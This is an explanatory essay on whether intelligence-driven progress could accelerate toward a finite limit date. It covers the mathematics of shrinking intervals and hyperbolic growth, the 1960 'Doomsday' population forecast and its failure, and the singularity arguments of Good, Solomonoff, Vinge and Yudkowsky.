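# Transitions that arrive ever faster: whether progress driven by intelligence would accelerate toward a limit

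## The argument and the arithmetic behind it

Accelerating change is the idea that technological progress speeds up because each advance helps to produce the next. In the strongest version, great changes in human history have come at ever shorter intervals, and once machines do the inventing, the remaining changes would converge on a single date. The American historian Henry Adams developed an early version in 1909. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism for it when he described machines that design better machines. Transhumanists, who want to use technology to surpass human limits, adopted the idea in the 1990s, and economists and AI researchers published mathematical models of it in 2025 and 2026. Many of these writers call the outcome "the singularity", a term from mathematics, where it can mean a point at which a quantity grows without bound.

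A transition is a change large enough to alter how fast later changes come, such as farming, industry or, in the future, machine researchers. An interval is the calendar time between successive transitions, or between successive doublings of some quantity.

The argument is that people invent things by thinking, and a thinking machine would itself be an invention. Machines that could do an inventor's work would therefore build better machines, which would build their own successors sooner. Each transition would shorten the wait for the next. If each wait were shorter than the last by the same proportion, the waits would add up to a finite time, so all the transitions would happen before a fixed date, however many there were.

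### Intervals that add up to a finite time

Computer speed is the simplest case. Suppose that designers need two years of work to double the speed of computers, and that machines as good as human designers take over the job. After two years they have computers twice as fast, and they now run on those computers. The next doubling still takes them two years of work by their own clock, but only one year on the calendar. The one after that takes six months, and the next takes three. The tenth doubling takes 34 hours and the twentieth takes two minutes. These times add up to a limit of four years, by which point infinitely many doublings would have taken place.

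*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) credits this example to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who published it in 1985. *The Singularity* (Chalmers 2010) quotes a version that Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, posted online in 1996. Chalmers calls it a "speed explosion", in which each successive machine thinks faster but not necessarily better.

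The interval ratio, q, is the length of an interval divided by the length of the one before. In the example q is 0.5. If the first interval is T and q stays constant, the total is

S = T + qT + q²T + q³T + …

Multiplying every term by q gives the same series without its first term. So S − qS = T, and for any q below 1

S = T / (1 − q).

If the first interval is two years and each later one is half as long as the one before (q = 0.5), the total is 2 / (1 − 0.5), or 4 years. If each interval is only a tenth shorter than the last, q is 0.9 and the total is 2 / (1 − 0.9), or 20 years. At q = 1 every interval lasts two years, so the total grows without limit. Ten doublings take 20 years and a hundred take 200.

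The limit date is the date toward which a series of shrinking intervals converges. It is very sensitive to q, the ratio of each interval to the one before, when q is near 1. Raising q from 0.9 to 0.99 moves the date from 20 years away to 200, and at 1.01 there is no limit date. If the data are too rough to distinguish 0.99 from 1.01, we cannot determine whether the date is two centuries away or does not exist.

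### The same series as a law of growth

Most recent models replace the separate steps with a smooth curve. Their usual starting point is the equation

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is capability, on whatever scale the modeller chooses, and dA/dt is how fast it is rising at a given moment. The constant k sets the overall pace. The feedback exponent p does the important work: when A doubles, the speed of progress goes up by a factor of 2^p. (Ord and several other writers call this exponent r.)

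When p is below 1, doubling capability less than doubles the speed of progress. Growth can still be fast (at p = 1/2, A rises roughly with the square of time), but each doubling takes longer than the one before. When p equals 1, A grows by the same percentage every year, so its doubling time is constant. This is exponential growth, and it has no limit date. When p is above 1, the doubling time shrinks as a power of A. This is hyperbolic growth, and it ends in a finite-time singularity, meaning that A passes every finite value before a fixed date.

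The case p = 2 is easy to solve. Let A = 1 and k = 1 at the start, so that dA/dt = A². Each small gain dA then takes a time of dA/A². Adding up those times from 1 to A gives t = 1 − 1/A, which is the same as

A = 1 / (1 − t).

Capability reaches 2 at t = 1/2, 4 at t = 3/4 and 8 at t = 7/8. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and capability goes to infinity at t = 1. If one unit of time is four years, the first three doublings take two years, one year and six months, as in the example of the computer designers.

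The square has a simple origin. One factor of A is there because the designers improve their computers by a proportion, and the other because they work A times as fast. (If every gain came into use at once, instead of at the end of each doubling, the designers would reach their limit date after about 2.9 years rather than 4.)

For any p, each doubling takes q = 2^(1 − p) times as long as the one before, so the smooth curve and the series of steps describe the same growth. The economists Aghion, Jones and Jones give the limit date for every exponent p above 1. With k = 1 and a starting level of 1, that date is 1/(p − 1).

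| Feedback exponent p | Growth of A | Interval ratio q | Limit date (A = 1, k = 1 at the start) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | slower than exponential | 1.41 | none |
| 1 | exponential | 1 | none |
| 1.15 | hyperbolic | 0.90 | t = 6.7 |
| 2 | hyperbolic | 0.50 | t = 1 |

### Three claims that writers run together

The claim that progress is heading for a singularity may mean that progress speeds up, that it grows faster than exponentially, or that it reaches a limit at a finite date. Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counts nine meanings of the term, including accelerating change, infinite progress and an intelligence explosion, which is Good's name for machines designing better machines that design still better ones. He adds that few people, if any, find infinite progress plausible.

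Progress can speed up without growing faster than exponentially. An economy growing at 3 per cent a year doubles in about 23 years, as the computer scientist Ed Felten notes in *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post on the blog of Princeton's technology-policy centre, CITP. If its output starts at 100, it adds 3 in the first year, about 6 a year after 23 years, and about 12 a year after 46. The yearly gain keeps rising while the doubling time stays the same. Real economies have behaved much like this. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) shows output per head in the United States growing at a roughly constant average rate since 1820. Even a jump in the growth rate need not lead to further jumps. Among AI's possible effects on growth, Trammell and Korinek distinguish a permanent increase in the rate, like the one the Industrial Revolution brought,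 from a rate that keeps rising.

Growth can also be faster than exponential and still have no limit date. Ord's example is dA/dt = A log A, in which the growth rate rises with the logarithm of A. This is double exponential growth, meaning that the growth rate itself grows exponentially. Starting from A = 2, capability reaches 4 after 0.69 units of time, 8 after another 0.41 and 16 after another 0.29. Each doubling is shorter than the last, but by a shrinking proportion, so q rises toward 1 and their total duration grows without bound. A reaches 2 to the power of a thousand at t = 6.9 and 2 to the power of a million at t = 13.8, but it never becomes infinite. The intervals behave much like the series 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, which has no finite total, whereas 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 adds up to 1.

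Faster-than-exponential growth on a chart does not by itself imply a limit date. Suppose a measure of AI capability grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the month after, and the pattern held. Within a year the measure would be about 310 times its starting value, but Ord points out that such growth has no limit date. He thinks the standard equation, dA/dt = kA^p, has obscured this possibility. Any p even slightly above 1 brings a limit date, so all faster-than-exponential growth in this equation leads to one, but only because the modeller chose a power of A.

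Aghion, Jones and Jones call it a "Type I" growth explosion when growth rates rise without bound but stay finite at every moment, and a "Type II" explosion when output becomes infinite in finite time. They note that writers who predict a date for the singularity differ on which type they mean. Two people can therefore predict the same decade but disagree about whether growth will start to speed up then or output will become infinite.

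### What supports the argument, and what it assumes

Proponents draw on three kinds of support, the oldest of which is extrapolation from history. Trammell and Korinek write that the growth rate of the world economy has unambiguously risen over sufficiently long periods, even though it has been steady in rich countries for two centuries. How far such acceleration extends is disputed. Felten wrote in a blog post that virtually nothing in nature or human affairs grows faster than exponentially. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied in a comment that population once grew at 0.001 per cent a year, then at 0.01, then at 0.1, then at 1. At those rates, the doubling time falls from about 70,000 years to about 70.

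A separate argument rests on machines that design their own successors, and it does not depend on past trends. Sandberg doubts that historical data could confirm or refute an intelligence explosion, since the mechanism would start only once such machines existed. Chalmers treats the intelligence explosion and the speed explosion as logically independent, then combines them. Suppose a machine takes two years by its own clock to produce a successor that is twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent. If every successor can do the same, infinitely many generations fit into four calendar years.

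The newest support comes from economists' estimates of the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If AI systems supply the effort, making software more efficient has the same effect as adding researchers. If r is above 1, each doubling of effort then produces more than one doubling of efficiency, and the intervals between doublings shrink.

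Whichever support a writer prefers, a limit date depends on four assumptions.

1. The loop closes without slower outside help. Machines must do every part of a step that would otherwise hold it to human speed. How many parts that is depends on whether one kind of work can make up for another. In the models of Aghion and colleagues, automating a large enough share of tasks can suffice when tasks substitute for one another fairly well; when they do not, machines have to take over all of them.

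2. Each step gets no harder than the gain in speed can offset. The computer designers needed two years of work for every doubling. If each doubling instead took 1.8 times as much work as the one before, while their speed still doubled, q would be 0.9. At twice the work q would be 1, and the limit date would disappear. Chalmers calls the matching assumption for intelligence a "proportionality thesis": a more intelligent system is better, in at least the same proportion, at designing intelligent systems.

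3. No part of a step has a minimum duration. Ord calls the time for one round of the loop, in which an AI system helps to produce its improved successor, the generation time, and he proves that a limit date requires it to shrink toward zero fast enough for all the rounds to fit into a finite time. If no doubling could take less than a month, the designers' intervals would run 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months and then stay at one month, which is exponential growth.

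4. No ceiling comes first. Physical law may cap speed or intelligence, and a cap can also arise from gains that dwindle. Chalmers gives the case of a 10 per cent improvement that leads to one of 5 per cent, then 2.5, and so on; an endless series of such steps raises intelligence by only about 21 per cent in all. Few proponents expect any real quantity to become infinite, and both Sandberg and Ord read a singularity in a model as a sign of where the model stops applying. The ceiling therefore has to lie a long way above the starting point, but it need not be absent. Ten doublings would make the designers' computers a thousand times faster, and they would be over within four years whether or not an eleventh followed.

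## Early forecasts from accelerating history, 1909–1960

Henry Adams tried to use the lengths of past historical periods to work out when accelerating history would end. He finished his essay "The Rule of Phase Applied to History" in January 1909, and his brother Brooks published it after Henry's death in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma* (Adams, 1919). Adams took his central idea from physical chemistry. Ice, water and steam are phases of one substance, and each turns abruptly into the next at a critical point of temperature and pressure. Adams proposed that human thought also passes through phases. In his account, the forces of nature that people might use attract thought as the sun attracts a comet, and thought speeds up until it abruptly changes direction.

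Adams thought it beyond dispute that one such break came between 1500 and 1700, when Galileo, Bacon, Descartes and others turned European thought from religion toward mechanics. He dated the "Mechanical Phase" from 1600 to 1900, a span of 300 years, ending it around the time when radium and electromagnetism had alarmed physicists as much as Galileo had once alarmed the Church. To date the other phases, he chose a law of squares, in which the average speed of thought in each phase is the square of its speed in the phase before. Under this rule, each phase lasts the square root of the number of years in the previous one.

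| Phase | Duration | End |
|---|---|---|
| Religious | 90,000 years | 1600 |
| Mechanical | 300 years | 1900 |
| Electric | about 17.5 years | 1917 |
| Ethereal | about 4 years | 1921 |

Adams wrote that thought would come to "the limit of its possibilities" in 1921. He added that a physicist might prefer to end the Mechanical Phase in 2000, which would put the limit in about 2025. Both dates have passed. After the limit, he could imagine either a very long stationary period or a control of cosmic forces with consequences as surprising as the change of water to vapour. He offered all this as a guess and left it to physicists to find the true values.

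Adams's scheme rests on very little evidence. The 90,000 years are 300 squared, and their only outside support is that few anthropologists of the time would date the origin of thought to less than 100,000 years ago. Like later compilers of historical milestones, Adams had to decide for himself which changes counted. His one measured figure is for the nineteenth century, when he says the power at society's disposal grew a thousandfold, or ten doublings. A constant doubling time of ten years would produce the same increase, so the figure fits ordinary exponential growth, which has no limit date.

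### Square roots do not lead to a limit

Adams's rule has no limit date either. The Ethereal Phase of about 4 years would be followed by phases of 2.0, 1.4, 1.2 and 1.1 years. Repeated square roots of any number above 1 tend to 1, so every later phase would still last slightly more than a year. The first ten phases after the Ethereal Phase would take about 12 years in total, and the first hundred about 102. The interval ratio q starts at 0.06, when 300 years give way to 17, and rises through 0.24, 0.49 and 0.70 toward 1. Adams stopped at the Ethereal Phase, though the square-root rule doesn't require it, because thought would then have no subject left but itself, in the form of pure mathematics and metaphysics.

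The choice of unit is a worse problem. Three hundred years are 3,600 months. The square root of 3,600 is 60, so the Electric Phase would last five years, the Ethereal Phase would last under eight months, and thought would have reached its limit in 1905, before Adams wrote the essay. Counted in millennia, the Mechanical Phase lasted 0.3, whose square root is 0.55. The next phase would then go on for 548 years, and history would be slowing down. A real law of history could not depend on whether people count in months or millennia. (A constant interval ratio avoids the difficulty, since a ratio has no unit.)

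Half a century later, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recorded a similar impression, without numbers. In *John von Neumann* (1958), he remembered his friend and fellow mathematician, who had died the year before. He recalled a conversation between them that centred on the accelerating progress of technology and changes in the way people live. These made it look as though humanity were nearing "some essential singularity", after which life could not go on in any familiar form.

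Writers on the singularity often quote this sentence, but Ulam claims very little in it. He says only that progress appears to be approaching a singularity. He gives no date or law of growth, does not mention machines that design machines, and does not make clear which of the two men chose the word "singularity". In mathematics, an *essential* singularity is a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value, which is wilder behaviour than going to infinity. If the two men meant the term strictly, they were talking about an unpredictable future more than about infinite growth, but one sentence is not enough to tell whether they did.

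### A population equation with a limit date

Two years after Ulam's memoir, *Science* published a forecast that did have a law of growth, data and a margin of error. In *Doomsday* (1960), von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, of the University of Illinois electrical engineering department, took human population growth as their test case.

Students of animal populations usually assume that crowding slows growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so the growth rate per fly falls as their numbers rise, and the population levels off. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that this need not hold for creatures that can communicate. Without communication, each individual plays against all the others in a game where one player's gain is nearly always another's loss. With it, individuals can form coalitions, until the whole population acts like a single player whose only opponent is nature. A bigger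 coalition may be better at overcoming hazards and improving living conditions. The growth rate per head would then rise with the number of heads. (In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer would make technology the link between the two.)

Put as an equation, with N for the number of people, a for a constant and p for the feedback exponent, this is

dN/dt = aN^p

with p above 1. It is the equation of the previous section, with people in place of capability, and its solution is

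N = K / (t₀ − t)^(1/(p − 1)).

Here t is the date, K sets the size of the population, and t₀ is the limit date, which the authors called "doomsday". Since they had assumed a p above 1, they could use the data to estimate when the population would become infinite, but not to test whether it would. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at the University of Edinburgh, says in Asharq Al-Awsat's *عندما أخطأ العلماء في موعد نهاية العالم* (2026) that the way people build a model determines in advance which results it can give.

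For data, the authors collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to the 1950s, leaving out any that seemed to be copies of another. They then looked for the constants that made the squared errors as small as possible. The limit date came out at 2026.87, give or take 5.50 years, K at 1.79 × 10¹¹ and the exponent 1/(p − 1) at 0.990, with a margin of 0.009. The fitted equation is therefore

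N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.990

and the feedback exponent p is 2.01. The typical gap between the curve and the estimates was about 7 per cent.

Because p is so close to 2, the interval ratio is about 0.5, as it was for the computer designers. A century before the limit date, the next doubling takes about 50 years, and the one after that takes about 25.

The decimal .87 falls in mid-November, and 13 November 2026 is a Friday. 13 November was also von Foerster's birthday, as IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction* notes. The estimate had a margin of five and a half years on either side, so naming the day was a joke, but the authors defended the decade. They calculated that, with the population figures available in their times, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They put their accuracy at about ten years.

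Von Foerster and colleagues also used the fit to argue against the pessimists of their day, who expected famine. The population had stayed close to the curve for two thousand years, through several technological revolutions, so they concluded that technology had always made it possible to feed the growing population and would continue to do so for at least three more generations. They predicted that their great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve. To avoid this, they proposed a control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat", that would roughly halve the birth rate, to a little over two children per family.

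The equation, run backwards, gives a conceivable population of about 200,000 a million years ago, but it puts the first human 200 billion years ago. The authors knew that this was many times the age of the universe. They remarked that the assumption of communication loses its meaning so far back, but they did not apply the same caution to the years ahead.

### What happened to the forecast

The table compares the equation's results for 1 January of each year with the actual population. Muir (2024), in *Occasional Paper*, a blog post on the United Nations' projections, gives populations of 4 billion for 1974 and 8.2 billion for 2024, and an increase of about 2.2 billion over the previous 25 years. The 2026 figure comes from Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026).

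| Year | Equation of 1960 | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 3.5 billion | 4.0 billion |
| 1999 | 6.6 billion | about 6.0 billion |
| 2024 | 63 billion | 8.2 billion |
| 2026 | 205 billion | 8.3 billion |

The margin of error is too small to explain how far off the later figures are. If the limit date is the full 5.5 years later and the other constants stay the same, the equation still gives 22 billion for 2024.

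But the forecast looked good for a long time. *Science* published two batches of letters about it in 1961, some calling the conclusion absurd, and the authors replied in April 1962 with "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies". The journal later published James Serrin's "Is Doomsday on Target?" (1975) and Stuart Umpleby's "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987), both of which Umpleby lists on his website in *Papers on World Population*. The table shows that population was ahead of schedule in the 1970s, with about 14 per cent more people in 1974 than the equation required. In Tribune Online's *Scientist reacts to 1960 article predicting world will end on November 13* (2026), the historian Alan MacEachern says that the population began to fall behind only around 1993, and judges that the equation had done better than most demographers' forecasts in the 1970s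 and 1980s.

By then the growth rate had been falling for thirty years. It peaked at about 2.3 per cent a year in 1963, according to IBTimes UK. The equation required only 1.55 per cent that year, so the population was pulling ahead of the curve just as the acceleration ended. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Popular Science that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right". The curve took three decades to catch up with the population. The population grew by about 1.6 per cent a year from 1974 to 1999 and by about 1.3 per cent from 1999 to 2024, while the equation required 1.9 per cent in 1974, 3.6 per cent in 1999 and 34 per cent in 2024. The growth rate was a better test of the forecast than the population total, which stayed level with or ahead of the curve for a generation after the forecast's central assumption had failed.

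The date passed uneventfully. UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true*, published on the day, describes the 1960 model as exponential. This is a common mistake; an exponential curve would not have given a date. The world's population is still growing, and IBTimes UK reports a United Nations projection that it will peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

The birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, as MacEachern points out, which is roughly the cut the authors wanted. No worldwide control mechanism caused the fall, although some governments used force. Asharq Al-Awsat mentions compulsory sterilisation in South Asia and China's one-child policy. The population is still growing, partly because people now live longer.

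### One curve or several

The physicist Victor Yakovenko repeated the exercise with a much longer record in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025). He used population estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and plotted 1/N, the inverse of the population, against time. Hyperbolic growth is easy to recognise on this plot because, if N is proportional to 1/(t₀ − t), 1/N falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the limit date, t₀.

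He found three regimes of growth before the recent slowdown.

| Period | Growth | Limit date of the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–3000 BCE | close to exponential, nearly tripling in 2,800 years | none |
| 3000 BCE–1700 CE | faster than exponential | 3130 |
| 1700–2000 | hyperbolic | 2030 |

The most recent regime confirms the 1960 result to within a few years, but the earlier ones count against it. Von Foerster and his colleagues fitted one curve to two thousand years of population, while Yakovenko sees a break at about 1693, when the yearly increase in population roughly quadrupled. He attributes the break to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels, and notes that the amount of carbon dioxide in the air rose in proportion to population from 1700 to 2000. Fitting his earlier curve in 1700 would have given a limit date eleven centuries later than fitting the hyperbola in 2000. This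 is hard to reconcile with the claim that Elizabeth I could have found the date to within 110 years. The two analyses use different population estimates and formulas, but Yakovenko's limit date changes with the regime, so it is not a fixed property of human history.

Even within a single regime, the data do not determine the date very well, because changing the exponent can compensate for changing the date. Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, whose 2001 study Yakovenko discusses, tried limit dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050 on population figures up to 2000. Each gave a decent fit, with exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14 respectively.

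After 2000 the plotted points bend away from the straight line before it reaches zero. Yakovenko rounds off the curve so that the infinite value becomes a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030, followed by a fall to 5.8 billion by 2062. Popular Science's figure of 8.3 billion for 2026 already exceeds that peak, though part of the excess may come from his use of World Bank totals, which run slightly below the UN's. Another physicist, Sergey Kapitza, had rounded off the same hyperbola differently and got a population that levels off and never declines. Neither could have determined from the hyperbolic part of the record whether the population would decline or level off.

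Yakovenko explains the slowdown by arguing that a population cannot keep changing faster than the people in it live and die. In his fitted curve, the growth time (how long a population would take to grow 2.7-fold at its current rate) never falls below 64 years, about the length of a human life. A minimum like this would rule out a limit date in any model. It is doubtful as an explanation of what happened to population, because growth was 2.3 per cent in 1963, which means the growth time had already fallen to 43 years when growth began to slow.

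Changes in how people live explain the turn better. IBTimes UK lists easier access to contraception, more education and paid work for women, and the move to cities. The 1960 argument depended on two links. More people had to mean a greater ability to overcome nature, and people had to turn that ability into more surviving children. For two thousand years both links held well enough to keep population totals near a smooth curve. The second link broke when richer and better connected populations began to have fewer children, even though larger populations may well have kept producing more inventions. The close fit had tested the links only in combination and only in the past, so it was no evidence that either would last. Anyone who replaces people with machines in this equation has to show separately that better machines will lead to more research and that more research will keep leading to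 better machines.

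## Machines that speed up their own designers, 1965–1996

The 1960 population forecast worked only as long as people used their growing abilities to raise more children. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good described a feedback loop that did not depend on births. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

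Chalmers spells out the reasoning. A machine more intelligent than people is better than people at designing machines, so it can design one more intelligent than any that people can design. People designed the first machine, so that machine can design one more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor, and so on.

Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, which did not happen. His passage on the intelligence explosion puts the machines in order of intelligence but gives no estimate of how long the first would take to design the second. If every machine took ten years to design its successor, or twice as long as its predecessor had taken, intelligence would still rise at each step, but the dates would not approach a limit.

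### Solomonoff's machine researchers

Twenty years after Good, Solomonoff (1985) worked out a timetable in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. It had seven milestones, only the first of which had already happened.

| Milestone | What it is | Solomonoff's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A | Modern AI research begins at a summer meeting at Dartmouth | 1956 |
| B | A general theory of problem solving | 1 to 50 years after 1985, most likely 2 to 25 |
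| C | A machine that can usefully work on improving itself | perhaps 5 or 10 years after B |
| D | A machine that can read almost any English text and use what it learns | perhaps 5 or 10 years after B |
| E | A machine about as good as a person at solving problems in fields such as mathematics and science | a few years after C and D |
| F | Machines with about the capacity of the whole computer science community | about 10 years after E |
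| G | Machines with many times that capacity | about 11 years after F |

Solomonoff saw Milestone B as the bottleneck. Too few people were working on general theory, and the commercial success of expert systems, programs that store the knowledge of one narrow field, was drawing bright students into industry. Attempts to make programs improve themselves had a poor record too. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had failed to get their General Problem Solver to improve its own methods, and Douglas Lenat could not get his program Eurisko to devise good rules of thumb for itself.

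The estimate for Milestone G comes from a pair of equations. Solomonoff let c stand for the size of the computer science community, counting machines as well as people, and set it to 1 at the start. Money spent on computers adds machine researchers:

dc/dt = sx

Here s is the rate of spending and x is the amount of computing that a dollar buys, which also starts at 1. The researchers, in turn, make computing cheaper:

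d(ln x)/dt = ac

The percentage rate at which x grows is therefore proportional to the number of researchers. Computing costs were halving about every four years with only people doing the research, so the constant a is ln 2 / 4, or 0.173. If the community doubles in size, costs halve every two years. (Solomonoff writes R for s and A for a.)

To combine the equations, note that the second one means dx/dt = acx. Multiplying both sides by s, and replacing sx with dc/dt, gives s dx/dt = ac dc/dt. Adding up the changes from the starting point, where c and x are both 1, gives sx = s + a(c² − 1)/2. Since sx is dc/dt,

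dc/dt = a(c² − 1)/2 + s.

Once c is well above 1, the squared term dominates and the feedback exponent p is 2, as it was for the population curve. For any positive rate of spending, c becomes infinite in a finite time. If s = 1, meaning that a year's spending at the starting price would buy machines equal to the entire human community, Solomonoff's curve becomes infinite after 4.62 years. With a tenth of that spending it takes 11.11 years, and with a hundredth, 21.51. (The exact solutions are each about 0.1 years shorter than his printed figures.) The level of spending has so little effect on these times because spending is needed only to start the growth.

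Solomonoff started this calculation in 2025. He guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985, so ten thousand such machines, which he treated as equivalent to the computer science community, would have cost 100 billion. If the price halved every four years, it would fall to 100 million by 2025. Spending ten million dollars a year would then make s equal to 0.1, which puts the limit date in about 2036. The first four doublings of c would take 5.3, 2.8, 1.4 and 0.7 years.

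He did not believe in the infinity. He wrote that infinities like this one in science usually show that the equations are breaking down. But he thought it very likely that the community could grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years, and compared the effect to a single year that brought relativity, cars, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, nuclear weapons, lasers and computers.

By Solomonoff's equations, even hundredfold growth (c = 100) requires computing to become about 8,700 times cheaper after 2025, on top of the thousandfold fall in cost he expected before then. At the old pace, the further fall would take another 52 years. Solomonoff saw new technologies coming that could keep costs falling for "several more orders of magnitude", and admitted that beyond those he had only faith based on past performance. He also assumed that doubling the number of researchers would always double the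 rate of improvement, however much of the easy work they had already done.

Chalmers credits Solomonoff with the speed explosion, but progress in Solomonoff's equations speeds up because cheaper computers make more researchers affordable, not because any researcher thinks faster. Having more researchers is equivalent to having faster ones only if a thousand can do in a day what one could do in a thousand days, which is impossible when each step depends on the result of the last. Solomonoff worried more that his equations understated the speedup. In an afterthought, he argued that one large machine would be much more productive than the same computing power divided among separate minds, because its parts could share their thoughts in full detail, while scientists have to put theirs into words.

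### Vinge's date and the limit on prediction

Chalmers traces the term "singularity", as a name for this future, to a 1983 article by Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer who taught mathematical sciences at San Diego State University. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) gave a fuller account and brought the term into wider use. Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He would be surprised, he wrote, if such intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030.

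Vinge's date is for the arrival of the first greater-than-human intelligence. He does not calculate a limit date, and he bases the forecast largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. That basis was shaky even then, because researchers disagreed widely about how far hardware lagged behind the brain. Vinge reports that most participants at a 1992 workshop agreed with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who would soon write growth equations of his own, that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. Some thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of it, while others suspected that single neurons do so much computing that the gap might be a factor of ten billion.

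If the gap was that large, Vinge thought, the singularity might never come. Hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s, because people would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. In his essay, then, even the old exponential trend could continue only if enough design work was automated, and progress would become much faster than the trend if machines became more intelligent than people.

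Vinge says that greater-than-human intelligence would speed up progress, and he sees no reason why this progress would not include still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale". He argues by analogy with the difference between animals and people. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection can work, whereas people can try out possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. He expects an equally large change from machines that run such mental trials at much higher speeds. He calls the result "an exponential runaway" but gives no ratio between one interval and the next, so the essay doesn't establish whether the intervals add up to a finite time.

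For Vinge, the singularity is a point where "our models must be discarded", and what lies beyond it is unknowable rather than infinite. He describes science-fiction writers, whose job is to imagine specific futures, running into "an opaque wall across the future" that used to be millions of years away. One intelligence far enough above ours would make the future unknowable in this way, even if it never built a successor. Vinge distinguishes this from the idea in Ulam's account of a conversation with von Neumann, which he thinks was still about ordinary technological progress. Without superhuman minds, he says, ordinary progress would only produce a glut of technical riches that nobody could properly absorb.

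### "Staring into the Singularity", line by line

Yudkowsky posted the shortest statement of the argument to the mailing list of the Extropians, a transhumanist group, in November 1996. On 18 November he announced a web page called "Staring into the Singularity", which opens with a longer version. Papworth (2005) copied this opening onto her blog in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*. The passage begins with one sentence about computers and rewords it twice, adding a new assumption each time.

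"Computing speed doubles every two years" describes a trend without explaining its cause. If the trend continues, it gives exponential growth by itself. Eugene Leitl replied on the list in 1996 that computer power was not doubling every two years. He wrote that memory bandwidth was hardly rising, and that after one more jump chipmakers would reach the limits of printing circuits with light and have to wait for nanotechnology.

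Saying that computing speed doubles every two years of work, rather than every two years, treats research as the cause and calendar time as relevant only because people work during it. This assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work, however advanced computers already are, and that factories, money and tests never limit the pace. The past trend cannot establish this, because speeds could still have doubled every two years if each doubling had taken more work than the last and the industry had hired more engineers to do it.

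"Computing speed doubles every two subjective years of work" measures time in years as the worker experiences them, so a machine mind running at twice human speed experiences two years in one calendar year. For human engineers the change makes no difference, because their brains run at the same speed whatever computers they use. In a later essay, *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky imagined giving Intel's engineers computers from many years in the future, sealed so that they could not copy the technology. He did not expect the doubling time to fall to a tenth of its length. The new wording matters only when the computers do the thinking. Applying it then means assuming that they do all of it, that doubling their speed halves the time for every part of the job, and that they move onto each new computer as soon as they have designed it.

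Once machines match human researchers, the intervals halve as they did for the computer designers, and the passage ends with the word "Singularity". The economist Robin Hanson objected on the list in 1996 that Yudkowsky would need a more detailed argument for doubling every two *subjective* years. He was right to question this step, because no researcher had ever worked at twice human speed and there was no record of how that would affect the doubling time. Replacing calendar years with subjective years makes a new claim about an untested situation, rather than stating a known law more exactly.

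Yudkowsky later conceded much of this. In a message to the list in September 1998, he wrote that he had meant the passage as an illustration of positive feedback, not a technical argument. He said that nothing justified continuing the doublings for ever, or assuming that machine researchers would have exactly the same abilities and doubling time as human ones. But he considered the scenario too cautious overall, because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any increase in intelligence beyond speed. He said that with the resources of a Manhattan Project and computers equal to a human brain, he could build a machine with greater than human scientific ability within five years, and that the singularity would come between an hour and a year later. On his website he now describes everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier as completely obsolete.

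### The date of 2021

In the passage that Papworth copied, Yudkowsky also wrote that, given the current speed of computers, the doubling time and an estimate of the brain's raw processing power, "the numbers match in: 2021". The date may not have been in the first version of the essay, because he revised it at least until May 2001, when he released version 1.2.5. Chalmers cites 2021 as the year Yudkowsky predicted for the singularity, but taken literally, it is the year when a computer matches a brain. The limit would come four years later, in 2025.

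Both years passed without a singularity. In 2021, people still ran the research that made computers faster, so the loop in the three lines had not closed and its arithmetic remained untested. The method of choosing a starting date, however, had failed. Chalmers had already objected to it in 2010 because the biggest obstacle to AI was finding the right algorithms, and a chart of hardware speeds cannot predict when that will happen.

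In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, published on 1 December 2021, Yudkowsky (2021) makes a similar objection to another forecast, which put strong AI in 2010. He treats the arrival date as the product of three factors. One, the availability of computing power, shows up as a steady line on a graph. The others, which include the rate of progress in cognitive science and algorithms, are unknown, and not knowing any one factor is enough to invalidate the whole prediction.

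### Faster minds and better minds

Hanson's other objection in 1996 was that computer power does not equal smartness. Someone replied on the list the same day that it doesn't have to, because if computers start out about as intelligent as people, advances in speed alone will bring about the singularity.

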